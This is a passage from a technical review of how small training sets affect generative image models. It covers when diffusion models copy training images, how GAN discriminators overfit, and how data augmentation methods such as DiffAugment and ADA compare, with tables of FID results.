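Two networks can learn the same wrong distribution if they share an inductive bias that doesn't fit the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested the effect of such biases by rearranging the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random rearrangement for every face. The rearrangement is reversible, so the best possible denoiser would do equally well on the original and scrambled faces, but the trained network did much worse on the scrambled ones. So 100,000 examples are enough for faces partly because the network's biases suit photographs, and the number may be far too low for data without a spatial layout, such as tables.

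### Counting copies on CIFAR-10

In the same year, Gu and colleagues trained a leading diffusion model of the time on subsets of CIFAR-10 and counted copies among 10,000 generated images. They found none with 50,000 training images, almost none with 10,000 or 20,000, and a noticeable number with 5,000. They then trained ten times longer, for 40,000 passes through the data. With 1,000 training images, more than 90 percent of the generated images were now copies, but with 5,000 the model still failed to reproduce much of its training set.

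One set of experiments compared settings by finding the largest training set at which at least 90 percent of the generated images were copies of training images. This was about 1,000 images for the standard network and about 5,000 for a network two and a half times as wide. Shrinking the images from 32×32 to 8×8 pixels raised the limit to about 8,000, because the same network can store more small images than large ones.

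That last result seems to contradict Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who found that larger images need more training examples before the error on unseen images matches the error on training images. But they enlarged the network along with the images, while Gu and colleagues kept its size fixed. Larger images are harder to memorize and harder to learn from, so as the training set grows, a network of fixed size may stop copying its training images well before it has enough examples to generate good new ones.

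### Model information on ImageNet

Pai, Stančević and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026). They drew random training sets of twelve sizes, from 10 to 100,000 images, from ImageNet's 1.27 million photographs, reduced to 64×64 pixels. For each training-set size and each of four U-Net sizes, from 6.7 to 83 million parameters, they trained four models, each on an independently drawn set.

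Their main measure, model information, is the amount that one generated image reveals about which model produced it, and therefore about the training set. If two models copy different photographs, a single image gives away its source. If both have learned the same distribution, an image reveals nothing. Formally, it is the mutual information between a randomly chosen trained model $\Phi$ and an image it generates, and one can compute it from the models' scores:

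$$I=\frac12\int g(t)^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert\nabla\log p_t^{\Phi}(x)-\nabla\log\bar p_t(x)\bigr\rVert^2\,dt$$

Here $p_t^{\Phi}$ is the distribution of one model's images after adding noise up to time $t$, $\bar p_t$ is the average of these distributions over all models, and $g(t)$ sets how fast the noise grows. The group used two of the four models to estimate the average and the other two to measure the distance from it. A check with ten models on pictures of clothing gave almost the same curve. The integral is infinite for a model that only copies its training images, so they stopped it at a small amount of remaining noise. The largest values in their results depend partly on that cut-off.

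They derived the shape of the curve from a model simple enough to solve. The data follow a bell curve with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, and the "trained model" is a bell curve with the covariance of the $N$ training samples. With $\eta=N/d$, the model information per direction is

$$\mathcal I(\eta)=\begin{cases}\ell(1-\eta)+\tfrac12\bigl[\eta\log\eta+\eta+(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)\bigr], & \eta<1\\[4pt]\tfrac12\bigl[1+(\eta-1)\log(1-1/\eta)\bigr], & \eta\ge1\end{cases}$$

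where $\ell$ depends only on the remaining noise. With fewer samples than directions, some directions have no variance at all, and which ones they are depends on the sample. Each of them adds $\ell$ to the total. Take $d=600$ and $\ell=6.9$. The information per direction is 3.36 with 300 samples, 0.50 with 600, 0.15 with 1,200 and 0.026 with 6,000. Beyond $N=d$ it soon shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

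In this model the change at $N=d$ is abrupt, but in real networks it is spread over more than a tenfold range of training-set sizes. Pai and colleagues therefore assume that the data consist of many independent groups of directions, some small and some large, and that the model stops memorizing a group once the number of images exceeds the group's size. The typical group size is the critical training-set size. They fitted the resulting law, which has nine parameters, to 48 combinations of network and training-set size. The law fits better than two generic curves they tried, but they acknowledge that the simple model has little in common with a neural network. For instance, it never reproduces an individual training example.

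The critical size grew with the network:

| Parameters | Critical size | Half of the output copied at about | Temporary peak in FID at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million | 350 images | 90 images | 400 images |
| 20 million | 511 images | 140 images | 630 images |
| 44 million | 673 images | 175 images | 1,000 images |
| 83 million | 836 images | 185 images | 1,000 images |

The last column marks a middle range in which the samples are new but blurred. FID first improves as the training set grows, because a model that copies more images covers more of the true distribution. When copying stops, FID gets worse, and it improves again only with further data. The largest network showed this clearly on CIFAR-10:

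| Training images (CIFAR-10) | Copies | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 710 | 61% | 30.6 |
| 2,900 | 0.1% | 89.2 |
| 6,500 | not listed | 23.1 |
| 50,000 | not listed | 7.8 |

When the training set grew from 710 to 2,900 images, the model stopped copying its training images but did not yet generate good new ones. Its FID got much worse, so FID alone is a misleading measure of this change.

To test the law, the group fitted it to only the three smaller networks and predicted the results for the largest one on 250,000 images. They correctly predicted no copies, and they predicted an FID of 33.5, compared with a measured 28.5. The predictions were worse in the middle of the transition. At 630 images, the predicted model information was 31,700 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the measured value was 20,100.

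### Where a few hundred images fall

These are the measured values for the largest ImageNet network:

| Training images | Model information (nats) | Share of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74,700 | 88% |
| 400 | 41,700 | 17% |
| 630 | 20,100 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 14,200 | 0.4% |
| 4,000 | 1,098 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 240 | 0 |

A few hundred images fall within the transition. With 400 training images, about one in six of the images the largest network generates is a copy. For the smallest network, less than 1 percent are copies, but its FID is at the temporary peak, so its images are new but poor. Pai and colleagues did not test 300 images, but a rough interpolation suggests that between 10 and 30 percent of the output would be copies, depending on the network. The face experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues pointed to a similar size, since copying began just as quality levelled off with about 333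 images. The agreement is partly luck, because the two studies used different images, networks and training methods.

The share of copies also understates how much the output depends on the training set. As the training set grows from 10 to 400 images, the share of copies drops from 88 to 17 percent, but model information drops by only 44 percent. Many of the generated images that are not counted as copies must therefore still reveal a lot about the training photographs. At 1,000 training images, copies have nearly disappeared, but model information is still about 60 times its value at 100,000.

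Each critical size applies to a particular length of training. Pai and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on every set of up to about 6,500 images, or 3,200 passes through a set of 400. Longer training should raise the critical size, because the time before copying begins grows with the number of images. The results of Gu and colleagues fit this. After 40,000 passes, their model copied more than 90 percent of the time with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the largest network of Pai and colleagues copied 61 percent of the time with 710 images after about 1,800 passes. The networks also differed, so training length may not explain the whole gap.

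The critical training set size also depends on the kind of image. For FFHQ faces at 64×64 pixels, it ranged from 203 for a network with 1.1 million parameters to 1,220 for one with 44 million. A set of 300 faces could therefore be above or well below the critical size, depending on the size of the network, which many users leave at its default.

### Following each run through training

Pai and colleagues compared models at the end of training, while Marion and Wu also tracked theirs during training. They trained U-Nets on the first 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 images of CIFAR-10 and, in separate runs, varied the network size from 3 to 201 million parameters. Larger training sets delayed copying, slowed it once it had begun, and improved the best quality the model reached before copying began. Larger networks began to copy sooner but also reached a higher best quality. Smaller batches and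 larger learning rates improved the best quality too.

At these sizes, a large network whose training is stopped in time generates better images than a small one, which complicates the advice to use a small network for a small dataset. With 300 images there may be no good point to stop. The experiments don't settle this, because their smallest set is about seven times as large. Marion and Wu chose that range because they had trouble finding a setting in which the model generated images of reasonable quality and eventually copied its training data within a practical amount of training.

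They found that FID against the training images and FID against unseen images rise and fall together. This happens because the two sets of real images are close to each other, so by the triangle inequality a set of generated images can't be much closer to one than to the other. The argument is weaker for very small sets, because sampling error alone puts two samples of 300 real images far apart in FID. A model that copies its training images can then score much better against them than against unseen images.

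Marion and Wu had expected these distances to fall until copying began and then to rise. In a typical run with 2,048 images and about 92 million parameters, the distances instead fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. In classifiers, double descent usually appears only in the error on unseen data, but here it appeared in the distances to both the training and the test images, so ordinary overfitting can't explain it. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learns coarse structure and fine detail at different speeds, but they found no meaningful pattern when they separated the loss by noise level. They noticed the same shape in the FID curve that Bonnaire and colleagues published for 1,024 faces, but not in their own similar experiments on ImageNet.

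On a small dataset, the first rise in FID is therefore a poor signal to stop training, because FID may later fall below its previous low. It is unclear whether this rise has the same cause as the peak that Pai and colleagues found when they varied the training set size.

### Dependence on the training set without copies

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured structural memorization, their term for a model's dependence on its training images that does not involve copying them. They added the same amount of noise to training images and unseen images, had the model reconstruct both, and divided the extra error on unseen images by the error on training images. This relative gap appeared in every model they tested and was largest at intermediate noise levels. It grew with longer training and larger networks, and it was much larger for the two CIFAR datasets than for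 ImageNet.

That comparison is weaker evidence about dataset size than a series of subsets would be, since CIFAR and ImageNet also differ in content and resolution. Kaiser and Kollmann support the comparison with a toy model whose training points lie on a circle. Adding points shrinks the gap, which is largest for unseen points halfway between two training points. They also divided CIFAR-10 into increasing numbers of classes and told the model which class each image belonged to. The gap grew with the number of classes, probably because each class then had fewer images. This matters for anyone who labels a small subgroup so that the model can generate it on request. It is still unknown how the gap relates to copying in the final images or to loss of privacy.

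A model can also repeat images that are not in its training set. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, looked for such repeats because something similar happens in associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and recover them from damaged versions. An overloaded memory develops spurious states, which are stable points that match no stored pattern. The example with two training points, −1 and +1, shows how one can arise. At a noise level of 1.5, the copying denoiser leaves only 0 unchanged, the point halfway between the two examples. At 0.5, the points that attract samples are almost exactly −1 and +1. In a fully fitted model, the intermediate point therefore stops attracting samples before the image is finished, so a spurious state can survive into the final image only if the network fits its training data imperfectly.

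*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reports the full experiment, which used four collections (digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and churches) and 38 training-set sizes for each, from two images up to the whole collection. Each model generated four times as many images as it was trained on, and these were sorted into three types. A memorized image is close to a training image. A spurious image is not, but it has a near-duplicate among the other generated images. A generalized image has no near-duplicate in either set. As the training sets grew, generalized images replaced memorized ones. Spurious images appeared mainly during this transition, peaking at about 4,900 training images for the churches. One model kept producing a shirt with a single sleeve, although every shirt in its training set had two sleeves or none. Another kept producing an aeroplane with a large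 wing that no training image had.

Pham and colleagues interpret these images as the first sign that a model can generalize, but add that their experiments do not prove that spurious states cause generalization. The usual tests for novelty can miss repetition among such images, because a model could pass by generating 50 new images ten times each. Comparing the generated images with one another reveals the repetition. The measured share of these images depends on thresholds that the group chose by looking at histograms and sample images. It also depends on how many images are generated, since the group detected more spurious patterns when they generated eight times the training set instead of four.

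### How a random subset differs from a small dataset

In most of these experiments, the small training set is a random sample from a large collection. A small dataset from a hospital or museum is collected differently, which can help or hurt the model.

A random subset of a varied dataset is also varied. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 300 random images from it would cover roughly 260 of them, most only once. A set of 300 scans from one clinic shows one kind of object, often from one machine, and should be easier to learn because it varies in fewer ways. Variety seems to matter less for whether a model copies its training images. When Gu and colleagues used one category of CIFAR-10 instead of ten, the largest set that the model could copy grew only slightly. Replacing some of the dog images with more varied ones had a similarly small effect.

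Repetition within a dataset is probably more important. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed near-duplicates before training, but field datasets often contain several photographs of one person or neighbouring slices of one scan. Like crops from the same tissue slide, these images give a model less variety to learn from than the same number of unrelated images, and the model may also copy the repeated content sooner.

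A random subset also has roughly the same proportions as the full collection. If a tenth of a large collection shows older people, a random subset of 300 images will usually include 20 to 40 such images, and the relative error shrinks as the subset grows. But if a clinic rarely sees older patients, more images from that clinic will not correct the shortage. Comparing two networks trained on separate halves of the clinic's images would not reveal it either, because they could agree perfectly while both generating too few older people.

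Pai and colleagues could see the peak where samples are new but blurred because they computed FID against 50,000 real images. Without such a reference, a test for copies will show an improvement when a model stops copying, and the accompanying loss of quality may be visible only to someone who looks at the pictures.

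## Experiments with data augmentation

When researchers cannot collect more images, they can still flip, shift or recolour the ones they have. In theory, this helps to the extent that the true distribution has the symmetry the alteration assumes. Most of the experiments concern GANs, in which a small dataset first harms the discriminator.

### How a discriminator overfits

Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, a GAN for high-resolution pictures, on subsets of the FFHQ faces and recorded the discriminator's outputs during training. At first, its outputs for real and generated images overlapped. They then drifted apart, and FID began to rise at about the point where they overlapped too little. This happened earlier with fewer training images, because the discriminator overfitted to them sooner. As it overfitted, its outputs for real faces held out of training became more and more like its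 outputs for generated images.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, measured the same effect through the discriminator's accuracy. They trained BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of a requested class, on 10 or 20 percent of CIFAR-10. The discriminator soon classified nearly all of its training images correctly, but its accuracy on held-out images fell below 30 percent, worse than guessing. Even with all 50,000 images, the gap between the two accuracies kept growing.

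Once the discriminator accepts little besides the training images, it rejects good new images along with bad ones, and its feedback no longer helps the generator improve. Karras and colleagues also found that the feedback came to depend on a handful of features, so the generator could produce nonsense in all the others.

Making the discriminator weaker helps, but less than augmentation does. With 10 percent of CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues lowered BigGAN's FID from 39.78 to 29.02 by cutting both networks to a quarter of their width. Their augmentation method lowered the FID of the full-width networks to 22.40. For StyleGAN2, a stronger penalty on abrupt changes in the discriminator's output reduced FID from 34.05 to 26.87, while augmentation reduced it to 14.50.

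### Where to apply the augmentation

Augmentation is simple for a classifier, because a shifted picture of a cat still shows a cat. A generative model learns the distribution of the pictures, so a GAN trained on shifted pictures learns to generate shifted pictures. Zhao and colleagues compared three places to apply augmentation, using BigGAN on all of CIFAR-10. They shifted images by up to an eighth of their size and filled the gap with black, blanked out a square half the size of the image (cutout), and varied brightness, contrast and saturation. The table gives the FID, computed from 10,000 generated images and the validation set.

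| Images that the augmentation alters | Shifts | Shifts and cutout | Shifts, cutout and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.59 | 9.59 | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 19.16 | 37.95 | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, when training the discriminator only | 100.13 | 114.14 | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, when training either network | 9.04 | 8.70 | 8.59 |

Altering only the real images makes the generator learn to produce black borders, blank squares and odd colours, because the discriminator receives real pictures that contain them. Stronger augmentation moves the output further from real photographs. Horizontal flips are usually the only exception, since a mirrored photograph still looks natural. Zhao and colleagues used flips in all their experiments.

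Another experiment instead altered both real and generated images when training the discriminator but left the generator's training step unchanged. The results were far worse. The discriminator classified altered images with more than 90 percent accuracy but recognized fewer than 10 percent of the unaltered generated images as generated. The generator's training step uses these unaltered images, so the generator was trained as if its images were already convincing and learned almost nothing.

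The successful method, which Zhao and colleagues call DiffAugment, alters every image that the discriminator receives, whichever network is training. With $T$ for the random alteration, both networks train on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(T(x))]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(T(G(z))))]$$

or on a variant of it. To update the generator, training has to work out how a small change in $G(z)$ would affect the discriminator's output, and that calculation passes through $T$. The alteration must therefore be differentiable. A shift qualifies because each output pixel is a copy of an input pixel. Rounding the colours to a few levels would not work, since a small change in the input would usually leave the output the same.

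### Results at 1,000 and at 100 images

The gain on the full CIFAR-10 was small, but it grew as the training set shrank. Zhao and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ and of a large collection of cat photographs, with and without DiffAugment, and computed FID against the full collections:

| Training images | Faces, without | Faces, with | Cats, without | Cats, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
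| 30,000 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 10.12 | 9.68 |
| 10,000 | 14.75 | 7.86 | 17.93 | 12.07 |
| 5,000 | 26.60 | 10.45 | 34.69 | 16.11 |
| 1,000 | 62.16 | 25.66 | 182.85 | 42.26 |

For faces, 1,000 images with augmentation gave an FID of about 25, roughly the same as 5,000 images without it. This is still five times the FID at 30,000 images. In the simulation by Karras and colleagues, FID near this level no longer separated a trained GAN from a program that replays its training faces.

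Zhao and colleagues also trained StyleGAN2 from scratch on five very small collections:

| Collection | Images | FID without | FID with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 100 | 80.20 | 46.87 |
| Grumpy cat | 100 | 48.90 | 27.08 |
| Panda | 100 | 34.27 | 12.06 |
| Cat faces | 160 | 71.71 | 42.44 |
| Dog faces | 389 | 130.19 | 58.85 |

These scores are harder to interpret because they compare 5,000 generated images with the training images themselves. A lower score could mean that the model generates better new images of pandas or that it copies the training images more closely.

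To check whether the generator had memorized its training images, Zhao and colleagues moved step by step from one random input to another and found that the generated images changed smoothly. A generator that had stored 100 separate pictures would be more likely to jump between them. This result suggests that the generator was not simply copying, but it does not measure how many of its images are copies. The GANs that Majhi and Bagchi trained on as few as 50 images produced no copies, which makes wholesale copying less likely here too.

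### When an augmentation leaks

Karras and colleagues worked out when a generator learns to produce unaltered images even though the discriminator receives only altered ones. Let $\mathcal{T}$ stand for the effect of the augmentation on a distribution of images. Successful training makes the altered distributions equal, so that $\mathcal{T}P_{\text{model}}=\mathcal{T}P_{\text{data}}$. If $\mathcal{T}$ is invertible, this equality holds only when $P_{\text{model}}=P_{\text{data}}$, so the augmentation does not leak into the generated images.

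Whether an augmentation leaks depends on how it changes the distribution of images, not on whether each image can be recovered. If an augmentation replaces 90 percent of all images with a black square, those images cannot be recovered, but the remaining 10 percent still show what the originals looked like. The augmentation therefore does not leak, although it would slow down training.

Rotation can leak. Suppose that all real photographs are upright and that, with probability $p$, the augmentation turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, each equally likely. An image stays upright if the augmentation skips it or picks 0 degrees, so the upright share of the altered real images is

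$$(1-p)+\frac p4=1-\frac{3p}{4}$$

and each of the other orientations has a share of $p/4$. If a share $a$ of the generated images is upright, then after the augmentation the upright share is $(1-p)\,a+p/4$. The two shares are equal only if $(1-p)\,a=1-p$. For any $p$ below 1 this forces $a=1$, so all generated images must be upright. At $p=1$ the equation holds for every $a$, and the generator can turn its images any way at all.

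Even below 1, the difference can be too small to have an effect. The table compares the real photographs with images from a faulty generator that produces half of its images upside down.

| Probability $p$ | Upright share, real | Upright share, faulty generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 points |
| 0.8 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 28.8% | 26.3% | 2.5 points |
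| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Karras and colleagues found that generated images always had the right orientation as long as $p$ stayed below about 0.85. When $p$ was close to 1, the generator picked an orientation at random. At values in between, it sometimes started with a wrong orientation and then partly drifted towards the right one. They attribute this to finite samples, the limits of the networks and the dynamics of training, and they treat 0.8 as the practical safety limit.

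They also proved that a wide range of augmentations, including flips, rotations, colour changes and cutout, do not leak if training skips them some of the time. Applying several such augmentations in a fixed order does not leak either, but choosing at random between two that are harmless on their own may. For example, leaving an image alone and turning it upside down are each reversible, but doing one or the other with equal probability destroys all information about which way up the images were.

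An earlier technique penalizes the discriminator for giving different outputs for an image and its altered version. Alterations then leak into the generated images, because the discriminator learns to ignore them and the generator can produce them without penalty. Karras and colleagues trained a GAN with this technique on 5,000 faces, using shifts as the alteration. The average of 10,000 generated faces was much blurrier than that of the real faces, because the generated ones had shifted positions. With their own method, the average matched the real one. Averaging is an easy way to check for leaked shifts in any collection whose images are all aligned.

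### Adjusting the strength during training

Karras and colleagues built their method, adaptive discriminator augmentation or ADA, around a single strength $p$. They started with 18 transformations in six groups:

- **Pixel copying:** mirroring, quarter-turns and shifts by whole pixels.
- **General geometry:** scaling in all directions or in one, rotation by any angle, and shifts by fractions of a pixel.
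- **Colour:** five changes, including brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- **Filtering:** four changes that strengthen or weaken coarse or fine detail.
- **Noise:** random noise added to the pixels.
- **Cutout:** a blank rectangle.

Each transformation runs with probability $p$, independently for every image. Models were trained on FFHQ subsets with many values of $p$. With 2,000 images, pixel copying and general geometry gave nearly all of the benefit, colour changes helped a little, and the other three groups, including cutout, were not particularly useful. Cutout had slightly improved BigGAN's FID on CIFAR-10, from 9.04 to 8.70, so its value may depend on the dataset or the network.

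They kept the first three groups, which contain 12 transformations. Each is applied with probability $p$, so even a moderate $p$ alters almost every image. At $p=0.3$, the probability that an image receives none of the 12 is $0.7^{12}$, or about 1.4 percent.

The best augmentation strength depended on the size of the dataset. Strong augmentation worked best with 2,000 images, and high values of $p$ helped less with 10,000. With 140,000 images (the 70,000 faces and their mirror images), every kind of augmentation made the results worse. Stronger augmentation also slowed training. To avoid searching for the best strength on each new dataset, the method measures overfitting during training and adjusts $p$ accordingly.

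Two signals turned out to work. Both use the discriminator's raw output, which is positive when it rates an image as more likely real than generated. Let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ be its average output for training images, held-out images and generated images, and let $q_+$ and $q_-$ be the shares of training images with positive and negative outputs:

$$r_v=\frac{m_1-m_2}{m_1-m_3}\qquad r_t=q_+-q_-$$

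Both are 0 without overfitting and 1 when it is complete. The first measures how far the outputs for held-out images have moved from those for training images towards those for generated ones. It needs a validation set, which few people with a small dataset can spare. The second needs only the training images. A value of 0.6 means that the discriminator rates 80 percent of them as real. Karras and colleagues chose $r_t$ with a target of 0.6. The adjustment then works as follows:

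1. Training starts with $p=0$.
2. After every four batches, or 256 images, the program computes $r_t$.
3. If $r_t$ is above 0.6, the program raises $p$ by a small fixed amount. If it is below, the program lowers $p$, but never below 0.
4. The new $p$ applies to all transformations in the training of both networks.

Each adjustment changes $p$ by a fixed amount of about 0.0005. Adjustments happen every 256 images, so $p$ needs about 500,000 images to rise from 0 to 1. Adjusting $p$ with either signal gave better results than the best constant $p$ from the search, because a constant strength tends to be too high early in training and too low later.

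The method has no built-in protection against leaking. With 2,000 faces, the signal kept increasing the augmentation until nearly every image went through every transformation, well beyond the safety limit of $p = 0.8$. FID began to worsen once $p$ passed about 0.5. Karras and colleagues concluded that their transformations were not powerful enough for so little data. With a few hundred images, the same problem would probably appear sooner, so it makes sense to cap $p$ and check the output for rotated or discoloured images.

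### Results on small collections

Karras and colleagues then trained StyleGAN2 from scratch on five small collections, with and without ADA. The KID values are in thousandths.

| Collection | Images | KID without | KID with | FID without | FID with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetFaces | 1,336 | 35.66 | 2.41 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
| BreCaHAD | 1,944 crops | 89.76 | 2.88 | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| AFHQ Cat | 5,153 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 5.13 | 3.55 |
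| AFHQ Dog | 4,739 | 9.62 | 1.16 | 19.37 | 7.40 |
| AFHQ Wild | 4,738 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 3.48 | 3.05 |

KID fell by a factor of about 15 for the museum faces and 31 for the breast tissue. FID fell much less, probably because much of the remaining FID is small-sample bias. Dataset size alone does not predict the gain, because the dog and wildlife sets are almost equal in size, but KID fell by a factor of eight for the dogs and less than two for the wildlife, where the unaugmented GAN was already good.

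The tissue images are especially well suited to augmentation by rotation. A microscope slide has no right way up, so an image given a quarter-turn is as plausible as the original, and it would do no harm if rotations leaked into the generated images.

Mirroring the training images themselves, instead of the discriminator's inputs, improved the FID of StyleGAN2 without ADA about as much as doubling the number of faces would have. In theory, a symmetry with two elements can't contribute more than this. With ADA, the improvement was somewhat smaller.

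Augmentation can help on large datasets, even though it did harm with 140,000 faces. Zhao and colleagues lowered BigGAN's FID on all of ImageNet from 7.62 to 6.80 using shifts alone. With a quarter of ImageNet, augmentation lowered the FID much more, from 25.37 to 13.28. The variety of the images may matter as much as their number, since ImageNet has more than a million images but only about 1,300 in each of its 1,000 classes.

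### Augmentation in diffusion models

A GAN can keep augmentations from leaking into its output because its generated images go through the same augmentation as the real ones before the discriminator compares them. A diffusion model has no such step and learns the distribution of the images it trains on. If a fifth of them are upside down, about a fifth of its output will be too, and smaller shares carry over in the same way.

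The remedy in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* is to give the network the augmentation settings as an additional input. Training takes geometric transformations from ADA, applies them to an image before adding noise, and passes the settings, such as the angle and the shift, to the network. To generate images, one sets them all to zero, which asks for an unaltered image. The gains were moderate:

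| Collection | FID without | FID with | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 1.97 | 4% |
| FFHQ, 64×64 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 8% |
| AFHQv2, 64×64 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 14% |

The largest improvement came on AFHQv2, the smallest of the three datasets, with about 15,000 images. With a second network design, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.01 (1.99 to 1.98). The researchers did not use augmentation on ImageNet because they saw no sign of overfitting.

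Even with this kind of augmentation, the training loss at augmentation settings of zero is lowest when the network returns the weighted average of the original training images, so a perfectly fitted model would copy them. Augmentation can help only because the network uses the same parameters for all settings and training ends before the fit is perfect.

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Score Augmentation for Diffusion Models*, proposed altering the noisy image instead of the clean one. Let $x_i$ be a training image, $s\,\epsilon$ the added noise, and $T$ an alteration with settings $\omega$. Their loss is

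$$\bigl\lVert D\bigl(T(x_i+s\,\epsilon),\,s,\,\omega\bigr)-T(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2$$

so the network receives an altered noisy image and has to return the altered clean one. The noise goes through the alteration as well. After a shift, for example, the strip along the edge is plain black with no noise in it, which reveals that a shift has taken place.

For shifts and cutout, the network therefore hardly needs $\omega$ as an input. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues got an FID of 2.53 without it and 2.48 with it. When they applied the same alterations to the clean images without supplying $\omega$, the FID was 11.02 because the black strips and squares leaked into the output.

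Rotation breaks the method unless the network receives the augmentation settings as an input. Gaussian noise looks the same after a quarter-turn, so nothing in the noisy image shows whether the photograph was rotated. Adding random quarter-turns without supplying the settings raised FID to 22.90, because the model treated rotated pictures as ordinary training images. With the settings supplied, FID fell to 2.21, which was better than without rotation. The paper recommends supplying the settings, which requires a small change to the network. People who fine-tune an existing model can avoid that change by using only augmentations that detectably alter the noise.

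Used alone, score augmentation did not beat the older approach:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | FFHQ | AFHQv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 4.05 | 5.26 | 5.69 |
| Score augmentation | 2.35 | 2.96 | 3.55 |
| Altered clean images, settings supplied | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.65 |
| Both | 2.05 | 2.72 | 2.30 |

Hou and colleagues report an FID of 4.05 for the unaugmented model on CIFAR-10, twice the 2.05 in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, although they used that paper's official code. One likely reason is that they scored every model at the end of training, while the unaugmented model's FID fell quickly to a minimum and then climbed. Scoring at the end overstates the benefit of augmentation for anyone who stops training at that minimum. Hou and colleagues report that score augmentation still beat the unaugmented model at its best.

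To test smaller training sets, they cut CIFAR-10 to 20,000 and 10,000 images. The unaugmented model got much worse as the data shrank, and score augmentation did better at both sizes. This is the weakest part of the evidence for small datasets, since 10,000 images is twice the upper limit of what researchers usually call limited data. They also warn that the method may need longer training when data are scarce, which is a risk because longer training is what lets a diffusion model start copying. Both groups judged their methods by FID, which does not detect copies, so their results don't show whether augmentation delays copying.

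### Withdrawing the augmentation in phases

Leaks are also a problem for likelihood-based models, which learn by making the probability they assign to the training images as high as possible. PixelCNN is a model of this kind. It breaks the probability of an image into a chain of predictions, each for one pixel given all the pixels before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Mimura (2024), in *Phased Data Augmentation for Training a Likelihood-Based Generative Model with Limited Data*, combined PixelCNN with a network that compresses each image into two small grids of codes, so the model predicts codes instead of pixels. Trained on 100 images without augmentation, the model produced pictures that resembled noise. With ordinary augmentation throughout training, the pictures were distorted.

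Mimura's solution is to start with strong augmentation and withdraw it step by step, so that the training data gradually return to their original distribution. Flips stay on the whole time, and the other alterations end in order of how strongly they distort the data, with the mildest first:

| Phase | Training steps | Rotation | Zoom | Colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | up to 180° either way | yes | 0.30 |
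| 2 | 10,000 | up to 18° either way | yes | 0.30 |
| 3 | 10,000 | none | yes | 0.30 |
| 4 | 10,000 | none | none | 0.30 |
| 5 | 5,000 | none | none | 0.15 |
| 6 | 5,000 | none | none | none |

The early phases are meant to teach the model what all faces have in common, and the later ones to stop it from producing rotated and discoloured images. The experiment used three separate sets of 100 FFHQ faces and one set of 100 cats. Compared with constant augmentation, the phased approach lowered FID from 263.21 to 169.62, from 240.66 to 140.46 and from 252.87 to 149.63 for the faces, and from 259.24 to 177.33 for the cats.

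The improvement is consistent across the four sets, but all the scores are poor and the generated images are still blurred. Mimura attributes this partly to the coarse grids of codes. The scores also come from only 100 real images, so a large part of each is bias. The last 5,000 steps use only the 100 original images and their mirror images. The model could begin to memorize them at this stage, which would improve its FID.

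### An independent retest

The original researchers ran most of these tests on their own methods. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, retested ADA and DiffAugment on collections they had cut down themselves. The faces came from a set of celebrity photographs, and the scenes showed beds, buildings, cabinets, cars, chairs and trees. These are the FID scores for StyleGAN2:

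| Training set | No augmentation | ADA | DiffAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 faces | 207.88 | 37.71 | 53.83 |
| 1,127 faces | 183.98 | 16.67 | 42.83 |
| 19,451 faces | 18.43 | 12.24 | 11.44 |
| 120 scenes | 274.14 | 233.99 | 250.88 |
| 1,200 scenes | 90.56 | 59.79 | 62.86 |
| 14,735 scenes | 21.08 | 16.09 | 16.22 |

Both methods improved FID in all six cases, so the main finding held for StyleGAN2, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the content. With about 120 images, ADA cut FID by more than 80 percent for faces but by only 15 percent for scenes, and the generated scenes were just patches of colour. De Mitri and colleagues suggest that faces are easier because their composition is simpler. Every portrait has eyes above a nose above a mouth, whereas a bedroom and a street share no layout, and shifting or recolouring 20 pictures of bedrooms does not provide new arrangements of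 furniture.

Some of the biggest gains are probably due in large part to a failed baseline. Zhao and colleagues measured an FID of 62.16 for StyleGAN2 without augmentation on 1,000 FFHQ faces. The corresponding score here, on 1,127 faces, is 183.98, which suggests that training collapsed. Any method that prevents such a collapse will appear to improve the score greatly.

The images were also worse than one would expect from their FID scores. With 119 faces, mode collapse was visible with both augmentation methods, although ADA's FID had dropped to 37.71. With 1,127 faces, ADA's FID of 16.67 was slightly better than the 18.22 that Karras and colleagues reported for their museum faces, but De Mitri and colleagues still saw noticeable distortions.

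DiffAugment did less well with BigGAN. It lowered FID from 220.28 to 130.74 for 1,127 faces and from 217.90 to 195.49 for 12,811 ImageNet pictures, but the results were still poor. For 119 faces, it raised FID from 278.97 to 390.61. BigGAN generates images by class, and the seven classes in the face set were eyebrows, eyeglasses, hair, hat, mouth, nose and skin. Almost every portrait shows a nose and a mouth, so the labels carried little information, which may have made the task harder.

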